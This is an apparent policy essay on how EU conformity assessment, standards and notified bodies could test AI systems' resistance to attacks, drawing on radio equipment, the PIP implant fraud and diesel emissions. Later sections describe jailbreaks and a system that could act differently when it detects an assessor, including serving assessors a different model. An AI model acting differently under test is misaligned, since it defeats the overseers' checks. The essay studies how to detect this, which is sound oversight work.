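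The chapter also provides for independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The results go into a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

On paper this is a more demanding test of jailbreaks than anything in Article 15, because the evaluator has to imitate an attacker. But it covers only the four risks, so a poem that reliably gets burglary advice out of a chatbot falls outside it. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. A recital of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 confirms that following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, and buyers get no certificate to rely on even when a company has done everything in the chapter.

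A firm that turns a chat model into a CV-ranking tool becomes the maker of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 15, though it may not know how its supplier trained the model to refuse requests. Article 25 therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs. When somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original maker must disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

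If the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office, rather than a national authority, generally supervises the system. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products and systems that law enforcement authorities provide. The AI Office can order access to the systems it supervises and appoint outside experts to examine them. If one of these systems needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for the assessment but must delegate the work to a notified body, which the maker pays.

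### The standards in December 2026

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and it amended the request in 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards. The Commission notes in the amended request that the usual limits on the presumption of conformity apply.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a fundamental step towards compliance. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it effect from 14 October. It appears to be the only AI Act standard cited so far. It supports Article 17, which requires makers to have procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and so on, so following it creates no presumption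 that a system is robust.

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is the most informative about attacks. National standards bodies have been able to comment on it since 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. Its public table of contents has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, designing and running the tests, how much the attacker is assumed to know, red-team testing (in which people play the attacker) and acceptance criteria, nearly all of which a robustness claim needs.

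The page numbers, though, suggest that the draft hardly has room to set a pass mark for each attack family. Adversarial testing takes up about a page, and red-team testing and acceptance criteria begin on the same page as the next chapter. The clause on threats to generative AI, including language models, is at most about a page long. According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but one of its principles lets a maker use alternatives when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, if it justifies them in its file. The maker will most likely set its own acceptance criteria within a prescribed method. The clauses that would settle this are not in the free sample, which stops partway through the definitions.

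The standards on robustness are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, lists a draft on "accuracy and robustness", prEN 18229-2, for January 2027. The abstract on the page describes transparency instead, presumably by mistake. Another DIN page shows that a separate project for a fifth part, on robustness alone, began on 4 August 2026. It lists no draft, and it isn't clear how the work will be divided between the two parts. DIN's *AI Conformity assessment framework* describes another planned standard, prEN 18285, on how to carry out internal control and assessments by notified bodies. That project began in October 2024 and also lists no draft.

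The timetable looks tight. iTeh Standards lists a Slovenian edition of the draft of EN 18286 dated January 2026, and the citation took effect nine months later. If the draft on accuracy and robustness moved as fast from January 2027, the Commission could cite it in October, less than two months before Article 15 starts to apply to Annex III systems. This rough estimate is optimistic, because experts probably find it easier to agree on management procedures than on attacks. The fifth part would need to move even faster.

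Article 15 applies even if there is no standard. Makers of credit-scoring software would still use internal control, but they would have no common test to follow or be compared against.

### Speed, consensus and secrecy

The standards were originally due by 30 April 2025. Late that year, Tamponi and colleagues reported that completion was expected in early 2026, but the standards were not finished by then either. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, in order to speed up the work. Legislators eventually extended the deadline for makers, citing the delayed standards as one of their main reasons.

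Part of the delay comes from how standards are developed. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. One advantage of consensus is that companies are more likely to use a test that their own engineers helped to design. But it also gives a company the chance to argue against including an attack that its model would fail.

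Outsiders can't easily find out whether this happens. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that JTC 21's minutes and its experts' affiliations were secret. When the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, it recorded that the group had also said big technology companies prevail in the process. That claim is hard to prove or refute without knowing the experts' affiliations.

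In its defence, the Commission says it supervises the work closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen took part in a review of all the drafts in February 2025. It will assess each finished standard with its own experts before citing it. Yet it had also told the complainant that the department responsible doesn't receive JTC 21's agendas and minutes directly and has no documents showing who the committee's experts work for. It also said it has no power to interfere in technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements. Many technical choices could match a requirement for "appropriate" robustness, so in practice the committee will decide which attacks a system has to withstand.

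In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. The 2024 ruling didn't decide whether the same holds for minutes and lists of participants. Bookshops still sell EN 18286 as a download. The AI Act, by contrast, is free to anyone, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the latest changes in colour.

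Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The decision, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards, but it made several suggestions on transparency. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced these publicly two days later. The Commission can encourage the standards bodies to be more open, but the suggestions don't bind the Commission or those bodies.

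There is a good reason to keep test prompts secret, as MLCommons does with some of its own, but it doesn't justify hiding who chose the method and the pass mark. Developers will learn this anyway, and the people affected by a credit-scoring system have an interest in knowing it.

### What happens after the first assessment

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in Annex I products and four for Annex III systems. The body can renew it after a reassessment, and must suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements and the maker doesn't fix the problem in time. Under internal control there is no certificate, only the maker's declaration, which has no expiry date.

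A certificate valid for four years may suit a lift, but that is a very long time to certify a language model's resistance to attacks, because makers often replace these models within months. In the meantime, notified bodies periodically audit the maker's quality management system and may retest the AI system when they do. A careful body could use those audits to try attacks that didn't exist when it issued the certificate, but the Act sets no schedule for this.

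Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If someone discovers that poems can bypass a model's safeguards, no new assessment is required, because the system hasn't changed. If the mater then retrains the model to resist poems, that may well be a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, the maker can avoid a new assessment by describing the changes in advance in the original one. This exception is sensible for small adjustments, but safety training on some attacks can make a model more vulnerable to others, and a planned update could do this without anyone being required to check. Requiring a new assessment for unplanned changes also gives makers some reason to delay unplanned fixes.

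Article 72 covers part of the gap by requiring the maker to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use them to check that it still complies. A maker that read about a new family of attacks and didn't test its system against them would struggle to show that it had done this. The Act leaves the frequency and content of such tests to the maker's monitoring plan. The original text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for that plan, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

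Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. The deadline is normally 15 days after the maker learns of the incident, but 10 days if somebody has died and two days for the most widespread cases and for disruption of critical infrastructure. A published jailbreak isn't a serious incident until it has led to harm of this kind. An authority may therefore first hear of an attack from a newspaper or a victim, even if the maker has known for months that it works.

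Some systems will be exempt from Article 15. The amendments moved the date it starts to apply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. A type of system already on the market by the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and a single unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. But a private employer could buy a CV-ranking system in 2031 that has never had to meet Article 15, because its maker sold the first copy in November 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since.

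## Radio equipment: a cybersecurity standard given only partial legal effect

Since 1 August 2025, many internet-connected radio products have had to meet cybersecurity requirements to be sold in the EU. Radio equipment means almost anything with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a mobile connection, so the rules cover baby monitors, smart watches, talking dolls and card readers. The Radio Equipment Directive states each essential requirement in one sentence. Roughly, a device must not harm the network, must protect personal data and privacy, and must guard against fraud.

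CEN and CENELEC wrote three standards to turn those sentences into requirements a laboratory can check. EN 18031-1 covers harm to networks, EN 18031-2 covers personal data (including in toys and childcare products), and EN 18031-3 covers equipment that handles money. In January 2025 the European Commission cited all three, but with restrictions. Its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) lists the cases in which a maker can follow a standard fully and still not get the presumption of conformity.

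### What the standards allowed

The first case concerns passwords and applies to all three standards. Their clauses on default passwords let a manufacturer give users the option of not setting or using a password. A camera could therefore meet the standard and still show its video to anyone who found it online. The Commission concluded that such a product doesn't properly address the risk of unauthorised access, so the standards give no presumption of conformity if a product lets the user go without a password.

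For toys and childcare equipment, EN 18031-2 has clauses on access control, the rules for who may do what with a device. The clauses allow role-based control, where permissions depend on a person's role, such as administrator or guest; discretionary control, where the owner of the data decides who sees it; mandatory control, where a fixed central policy decides; and "others". Some of these methods may leave a parent with no say over who talks to a child through a doll, so the Commission withheld the presumption of conformity from products that don't ensure control by a parent or guardian.

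The third case is the strictest because the Commission refused the presumption of conformity for the whole clause, even to a maker that combines all the methods it lists. The clause, in EN 18031-3, covers secure updates and accepts digital signatures, secure communication, access control, or other methods. The Commission found that none of these is enough on its own for equipment handling financial assets. It didn't explain what each one lacks, but a digital signature, for example, proves that an update came from the maker, yet an attacker might still install an old, correctly signed version with a known vulnerability.

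Under a further notice, the "rationale" and "guidance" sections have no legal effect. This changes little in practice because they contain explanations and examples rather than specifications.

The Commission found these faults by reading the standards and looking for the weakest product that could pass, without attacking any device.

### When the maker needs a notified body

Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a maker may use internal control for these requirements, checking conformity itself, only if it has fully applied cited harmonised standards. A maker that loses the presumption of conformity must therefore also involve a notified body. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains how this applies to each restriction.

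Suppose a baby monitor's maker follows EN 18031-2, requires the user to set a password and gives parents control over access. None of the restrictions applies, so the maker can assess the monitor without a notified body, sign the declaration and start selling. If the maker adds a "skip" button to the password screen, the monitor still meets the standard as written, but it loses the presumption of conformity with the privacy requirement and the maker must take it to a notified body. Most makers will presumably leave out the button because that is cheaper.

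A maker of card readers has no such option. If the update clause applies to its product, the product gets no presumption of conformity, "regardless of the design", and a notified body must assess it. The maker can choose between type examination and full quality assurance, but either way the notified body has to decide whether the reader's updates are secure enough, a question the standard was supposed to settle for everyone. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to do this work.

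The restrictions on passwords and parental control push makers towards a safer design, because the alternative is an expensive assessment by a notified body. The restriction on updates shifts the judgement to an outsider because the Commission didn't trust any of the listed methods by itself. All of these restrictions appear to remain in force. The Commission changed the same list of standards in September 2026, but the title of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2003* (2026) lists products such as base stations and tank-level radar and doesn't mention cybersecurity.

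### The same fire extinguisher in London and Paris

A restriction is part of the citation rather than the standard, so two authorities can give the same text different legal effects. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/165* (2025) cites EN 3-8:2021, which covers the construction and pressure testing of portable fire extinguishers, without restriction.

Britain has kept a similar system since leaving the EU, but it restricts the standard's legal effect. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Notice of Publication 0134/26* (2026), three parts of the standard give no presumption of conformity with British pressure-safety law: the burst test, the requirements for the base, and a sentence requiring the manufacturer itself to specify, declare and guarantee the minimum wall thickness. Passing the burst test therefore creates a presumption that an extinguisher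 is strong enough in the EU, as far as the standard covers the point, but not in Britain.

The entry gives no reasons, so we can only guess. The sentence on wall thickness is the most interesting for AI because it lets the manufacturer set the limit its own product must meet, as the draft AI cybersecurity standard probably will.

The European Commission has also had doubts about this family of standards. It refused, in its *Commission Decision of 10 February 2009* (2009), to publish the reference of EN 3-9:2006, which covers the pressure resistance of carbon dioxide extinguishers.

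### Objections, withdrawals and courts

The Commission can restrict a standard when first citing it, as it did for radio equipment. Once the standards bodies have finished their work, a member state or the European Parliament can also lodge a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards. The objector must explain in detail why the standard doesn't fully satisfy the requirements it is meant to cover. After consulting a committee of member states, the Commission can refuse to cite the standard or cite it with a restriction. If it has already cited the standard, it can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

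In January 2023 Sweden objected to a gap between test and use in EN 17476, a standard for gas appliances with a built-in cartridge. It objected because the standard didn't ensure that the appliances worked safely in the cold or on a slight slope, and argued that people who buy a gas heater for outdoor use will foreseeably use it in those conditions. Germany objected too, partly because users could put the parts back wrongly after cleaning. Germany also objected to EN 497, a standard for outdoor gas burners, which didn't require a device to cut off the gas when the flame goes out.

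The Commission agreed that both standards fell short and refused to cite either. The European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1750 de la Comisión* (2026), the Spanish text of the decision, gives the reasons. The decision is a useful precedent for AI robustness because the Commission rejected a standard partly for leaving out foreseeable conditions of use, such as a cold evening, and it is at least as foreseeable that someone will reword a request to an AI system.

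Less encouragingly, the decision took almost three and a half years. Sweden objected on 30 January 2023, the committee discussed the matter in October 2025, and the Commission decided on 20 July 2026. Since the Commission had never cited these standards, nobody had a presumption of conformity in the meantime. If a standard is already cited in the Official Journal, the presumption continues until the Commission acts. Several generations of AI models could easily be replaced before the Commission decides an objection to the robustness test meant to cover them.

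The Product Compliance Institute's *Results of the evaluation of the EU standardization strategy* (2025) summarises an evaluation that found the objection process lengthy, complex and inefficient. Objections are also rare. The European Commission's *Notification system*, a public register, contains just over 40 notices from June 2013 to December 2025, about three or four a year. The notices concern products such as toys, condoms, lifejackets and ride-on lawnmowers. None concerns cybersecurity, so the restrictions on EN 18031 came from the Commission's own review before citation.

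Even withdrawing a reference to a standard can be slow. When the Commission replaced its lists of pressure-equipment standards in 2025, it let some older references stay valid until set withdrawal dates. This delay is fair to a valve maker with unsold stock, but it would be a poor way to deal with a jailbreak that anyone can copy from a website.

National authorities can act sooner against a single product by rebutting the presumption. In *Global Garden Products* (T-474/15), Latvia had banned an Italian company's lawnmower and the Commission had found the ban justified. The EU's General Court dismissed the company's challenge in January 2017. Such a ban covers only one product, so other makers who follow the same standard keep their presumption. Under laws built on the 2008 framework, the Commission must start the slow objection procedure if it finds a ban justified and attributes the fault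 to the standard.

Private buyers have another route. In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), a builder sued the supplier of the crushed rock beneath a Dublin youth centre, blaming the rock for cracks in the floors and ceilings. In October 2016 the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the presumption didn't bind an Irish court deciding, under the ordinary law of sale, whether the rock was fit for use.

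A company that buys an AI system and suffers a loss when someone uses prompts to manipulate it could try the same argument. Complying with a standard would help the maker's defence but probably wouldn't end the case. Such a claim protects only a buyer with a contract and a good lawyer, and only after the damage is done. A job applicant whom the system ranked unfairly couldn't sue under the law of sale, having bought nothing from the maker.

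### What the October 2026 proposal would change

The Commission announced its proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Besides the faster timetable and the interim documents, the proposal includes firmer deadlines and, under certain conditions, wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, EUbusiness reports. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work. One reason for the reform, according to Adach, is uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards, which *James Elliott* did much to expose.

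Specifications written outside CEN and CENELEC could help AI testing, because the people who know most about jailbreaks mostly work elsewhere. Such specifications could also bring an existing benchmark into EU law with little change, which would make restrictions on legal effect more important.

The proposal would also require free access to standards that support EU law, through dedicated repositories. This is right in principle, but it would give attackers, as well as developers, free access to any attack prompts printed in a standard. A standard would therefore have to describe how to choose the attacks without including the prompts.

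The proposed Standardisation Regulation would strengthen standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, three small-business groups welcome the proposal's aims but call for stronger representation of small companies. EUbusiness mentions no change to formal objections, the part of the system that would matter most if a robustness test became outdated. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and they may add such a change.

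### A restriction for benchmark evidence

The password notice is a good model for AI. It leaves the rest of the standard alone and withdraws the presumption only from makers who use the weak option. Suppose a robustness standard let a maker prove resistance to attack with its score on a published benchmark. The Commission could cite it with this notice:

> This standard does not confer a presumption of conformity with the AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements if the maker applies the standard's clauses on resistance to attack using only test prompts and attack methods that were available to the system's developers before the test.

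The notice refers to what the developers could get, whether or not it was published, because a private set of prompts is no better than a published one once the developers have bought it or trained on it. A maker could still use a benchmark for part of its evidence, but to keep the presumption it would also need results from at least one held-out attack family, which the assessor keeps from the developer.

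A maker could try to satisfy the notice by adding five unfamiliar prompts to 10,000 familiar ones, since it would then no longer rely "only" on the familiar ones. A one-sentence notice can't specify how many new attacks are enough or how strong they must be, so the standard itself has to contain those test requirements. If it doesn't, the Commission would do better to copy the notice on updates and deny the presumption for the whole clause.

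Internal control creates a harder problem, since the developer and the tester work for the same company. If the notice were read strictly, every attack the company invents would count as available to its developers, and nobody could comply without outside help. A loose reading would let a company comply by having two colleagues promise not to talk to each other. A workable version would have to specify how separate the testers must be from the developers.

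The consequences would also be weaker than for radio equipment. Without the presumption of conformity, makers of facial recognition for crowds, and some makers of medical AI, would have to go through a notified body. But makers of hiring or credit software use internal control with or without a standard, so they would only have to justify their software's robustness without relying on one.

Makers could also challenge the notice in court, pointing out that the AI Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and requires only "appropriate" robustness. The Commission could reply with evidence such as the poetry study. That evidence is strong for chatbots refusing harmful requests but much weaker for systems that rank CVs or read X-rays. The Commission would need studies of those systems before restricting a standard that covers them.

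Finally, a notified body might find the same benchmark score adequate and issue the certificate, as the AI Act allows. The restriction would then have moved the decision to the notified body without providing a better test.

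## Breast implants: what a notified body must examine

The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, raised the legal question of how much a notified body must examine for itself. PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004 and 2009. The design file named a medical gel called Nusil, but a criminal investigation established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023).

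*Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), by Afssaps, the French agency then responsible for medical devices, reports that at least 90% of the substitute gel was an oil PIP bought from distributors of industrial chemicals. A small part was a product for protecting electronic components. PIP said it had no written procedure for making the gel. TÜV audited PIP's quality system six times during the fraud and found it compliant every time. The last of these audits was in January 2010, seven weeks before French inspectors discovered the gel.

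### How the fraud came out

Reports of ruptured PIP implants rose in 2008, but Afssaps didn't analyse that year's figures until mid-2009. After a surgeon's warning and a tip-off, it questioned the company, got inconsistent answers and decided to inspect the factory in March 2010. It was looking for a fault in design or production and didn't suspect fraud, so it gave PIP five days' notice. The day before the visit, the inspector received a photograph of drums of a silicone oil that PIP had never declared.

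Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that the inspectors later told the criminal court in Marseille that their first day went smoothly. On the second they saw, through the fence of another PIP site, containers labelled with a material they didn't know. By the time they had walked through the gate, the labels were gone. PIP's managers said the material had gone into about a thousand samples. The inspectors estimated there had been nine tonnes of it, which would have meant nine kilos per implant. One of them, Jean-Christophe Born, admitted that he might not have found the fraud without the photographs.

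France suspended sales of PIP's silicone implants on 29 March 2010. By then PIP had sold them in 71 countries, and the European Commission (2013) estimates that about 400,000 women received them. About 30,000 of those women were in France, according to the French agency's successor, ANSM (2013). By the end of 2012, 14,990 of them had had their implants removed, and at least one implant had failed in 5,048. Many of the removals were precautionary. French cancer experts found no evidence that PIP implants carried a higher risk of cancer than other brands, but the gel was an irritant and the implants ruptured more often.

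The agency was slow too. Mediapart describes an internal report which concluded that earlier action would have spared between 6,000 and 10,000 French women.

### What TÜV could have seen

The best evidence against PIP was in its own purchasing records. In 2004 it made about 20,000 silicone implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, but bought no Nusil gel. PIP had deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from the database, but it hadn't falsified the Nusil entries. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004. They could have discovered the fraud by comparing the number of implants made with the amount of Nusil gel bought, or by asking the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

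TÜV argued in court that this comparison was difficult. PIP bought many raw materials for several kinds of implant, so an auditor would have had to pick out one gel, work out how much of it the relevant implants needed, and allow for stock and cancelled orders. That would be a fair defence for missing a 10% discrepancy, but it is a poor one for missing that PIP had bought none of the main ingredient in a year of record production.

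The French authorities and courts disagreed about whether a surprise visit would have uncovered the fraud. Afssaps wrote that this was "not evident", given how well organised the fraud was. The appeal court whose findings the Cour de cassation reviewed thought that a surprise visit necessarily would have, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The court's view is better supported, because the court had the results of the criminal investigation, whereas Afssaps wrote its report before the trial. Afssaps also had some reason to emphasise how well PIP had hidden the gel, since it had not visited PIP itself between 2001 and 2010. The labels that vanished within minutes don't show that a surprise visit would have failed, because PIP was expecting the visit when this happened.

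After the discovery, a French laboratory tested PIP implants against EN ISO 14607, the standard for breast implants. The shells of the textured implants failed a stretching test, and those of the smooth implants were at the limit. Both kinds passed the fatigue test. The standard set no pass mark for resistance to a steady load. A laboratory that tested only smooth implants might therefore have passed a product with the wrong filling. It would have needed to compare the filling chemically with the design file to detect the difference.

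NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026) reports that the Commission added a breast implant standard to its list of harmonised standards for medical devices in June 2026, presumably a newer edition of EN ISO 14607. Even if meeting the standard gives a presumption of conformity, someone still has to check that the implants sold match the one described in the file.

### Schmitt and the French rulings

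Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never inspected its business records or had an implant examined. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the 1993 medical devices directive required of a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt* (C-219/15), sets out these facts.

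The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a maker's business records. The directive said only that it "may" visit unannounced. But a notified body had to suspend or withdraw a certificate if the maker no longer met the requirements, and it couldn't do that if it were free to ignore evidence that a device might not comply. Once it had such evidence, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when patients can claim compensation.

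This rule has a weakness, because an assessor that examines very little will rarely find evidence that obliges it to examine more. How well the rule works depends on what counts as evidence, a question French courts spent years considering.

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to pay back damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in October 2018. In early 2021 an appeal court in Versailles sided with TÜV, while one in Aix-en-Provence found it liable. The Aix court ordered it to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That May a Paris court also found against TÜV, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports.

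On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault in the Aix case, agreeing that the mismatch between gel and implants was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The duty can therefore be triggered by what an auditor noticed or by what a careful auditor would have noticed in the records it checked. The court quashed the damages award because the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings, from January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable for not making inspections that could have revealed the defect.

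TÜV Rheinland disputes all this. Its *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that the criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a company can be both deceived and careless. The document also maintains that TÜV's role was to verify procedures, not to test products. That was a reasonable reading of the old directive, which is the best argument for changing the law.

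### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

The European Commission first issued a recommendation on how notified bodies should carry out unannounced audits under the old directives, noting that there was no established practice for them. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made these audits compulsory. A notified body must now visit a manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and keep its plan for these visits secret. It must also test a sample of devices, from the factory or the market, against the technical file.

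For devices in the highest risk class, which includes breast implants, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amount of material bought matches the number of devices made, a comparison that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

The regulation also tightened the rules for designating notified bodies. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess each applicant. A lead auditor should generally audit the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row, and staff pay can't depend on the results of assessments.

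These rules add work for notified bodies and manufacturers. In 2023 the EU gave makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain certificates under the regulation, largely because notified bodies couldn't assess them all in time. A revision that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would reduce the work, in part by limiting unannounced audits to cases where there is a particular reason for one. That would save money for honest companies, which are presumably the majority. But it would also move the law back towards *Schmitt*, and TÜV audited a fraudulent company six times without seeing a reason for a surprise visit.

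### The model assessed and the model served

The AI Act is closer to the old directive than to the Medical Device Regulation. Where it requires a notified body at all, it leaves retesting during audits optional and doesn't mention unannounced visits. AI in medical devices goes through the medical device procedure, so the stricter rules apply to it.

The reasoning in *Schmitt* probably applies to AI, though no court has yet applied it there. The AI Act also requires a notified body to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a system stops meeting the requirements. If researchers publish an attack that works on a certified system, that is evidence that the system may not comply, and by the Court's logic the notified body can't wait for the next scheduled audit.

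For an AI model, the equivalent of the wrong gel is a difference between the version the assessor examined and the one customers use. Such a difference can arise without fraud. A company may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, switch off a filter that annoys business customers, or change the hidden instructions that come before every conversation. Any of these can change how often attacks succeed, even though the product keeps its name. In April 2025 Meta reached second place in LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had labelled the first one experimental, but many people who saw the ranking thought it described the released model.

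A surprise visit is less useful for AI than it was at PIP. Hiding drums takes people and time, but a company can send an assessor's questions to a different model in a fraction of a second, from anywhere. Even an honest maker can't easily prove which model it is running. It can give the assessor a hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. A matching hash proves that two files are the same, but not that the servers are using that file or that the filters around it are unchanged.

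Taking samples from the market is much easier with AI systems than with implants. An assessor can open an ordinary customer account under another name and repeat the attacks from the official test. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded in the official test and 90 of the same 1,000 succeed through the ordinary account, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the customer is getting something other than what the assessor approved. The account has to look ordinary because the system could otherwise behave differently for the assessor, as some diesel cars did when they detected a laboratory test. For software sold only to banks or employers, the assessor would need a customer's help.

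Records that a company keeps to run its business can also help. PIP left the most damaging entries in its purchasing records untouched, whereas its design file was useless as evidence of what it put in the implants because PIP wrote it for the assessor. An AI company's nearest equivalents to the purchasing records are its logs of which version answered which requests and its bills for computing power. If the servers assigned to the certified version could have handled only a tenth of the traffic, something else must have answered the rest.

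If the maker runs the attacks and hands over a table of results, the notified body is again only reviewing documents, even if every number is correct. The maker chose the attacks and the judge, and may have run the test several times before the run it reported. An assessor with too few staff to do all the testing could still choose the attacks, run a random sample of them itself and compare its results with the maker's.

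### Whether assessors have the skill

All this depends on notified bodies being able to attack an AI system competently, and there is little public evidence that they can. The expert's results in FAR.AI's tests showed that experience matters a great deal in this work. A notified body that employs only auditors could run a standard set of attacks but would miss much of what such an expert finds.

The AI Act provides for designating notified bodies by type of technology, which establishes that a body is competent on paper. A designating authority could learn more by giving each applicant a model with weaknesses the authority already knows about and counting how many the applicant finds. An applicant that found two out of twenty would not be fit to certify models, however good its procedures.

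Public authorities don't necessarily have more people to spare. In 2009 Afssaps had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for medical devices, who carried out 59 inspections in a market with several thousand manufacturers and distributors. Authorities would also have to compete with AI companies for people who are good at breaking models.

### The maker pays the assessor

A more basic objection is that the maker chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that finds too many faults may lose customers to a more lenient one. The Medical Device Regulation limits shopping around by forbidding a maker to apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and by requiring it to disclose earlier applications that it withdrew or that another body refused. The maker can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency.

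The PIP case doesn't prove that payment was the problem. Afssaps took no fees from PIP for certificates, yet it inspected the factory in 2001, declared every fault resolved and didn't return for almost nine years. A shortage of staff and a lack of suspicion would explain TÜV's failure too. But an assessor whose income depends on the maker has an additional reason not to be suspicious, and this probably makes some difference.

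Liability does give notified bodies a reason to check more thoroughly. At €3,000 each, 13,000 claimants would receive about €39 million, which should far exceed the cost of spending an extra day on the purchasing records. Liability works less well for AI, because it is hard to trace a rejected job application or a leaked document to an attack that the assessor should have tried. If claimants can't win, the threat of a lawsuit won't change much about how assessors test.

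The maker could still pay the notified body without choosing it. An authority could assign the body from a list and set the fee in advance, so that strict assessors would get as much work as lenient ones. Makers would lose the freedom to pick a body that knows their technology, which is a drawback while so few bodies know anything about attacking AI. But with few competent assessors to choose from, they would lose little choice.

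## Diesel cars: from a fixed laboratory cycle to varied road tests

Car makers apply for type approval, in which a public authority in one member state decides whether they may sell a type of vehicle throughout the EU. They use neither internal control nor a notified body. The presumption of conformity doesn't apply either, because the law itself sets the limits and prescribes the test. For years, diesel cars met the limit on nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health, in the laboratory but far exceeded it on the road. The EU eventually changed the laboratory test and added one on public roads, which makers couldn't prepare for so easily.

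### A test that every maker knew in advance

The Euro 5 standard limited a diesel car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 180 milligrams per kilometre, and Euro 6 lowered the limit to 80 in 2014. Until 2017, makers had to meet the limit only on a laboratory test, the New European Driving Cycle. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a judgment from the High Court in London on claims by about 1.6 million owners of diesel cars, describes the test in detail.

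The car stood on rollers in a room at 20–30°C, after at least six hours at about the same temperature. The driver followed a line on a monitor that showed the required speed for every second, and the rules also prescribed the gears. The cycle had four identical urban sections of 195 seconds each, then a faster section of 400 seconds. The whole test covered 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. At the hardest acceleration in the cycle, a car would need 33 seconds to reach 100 km/h.

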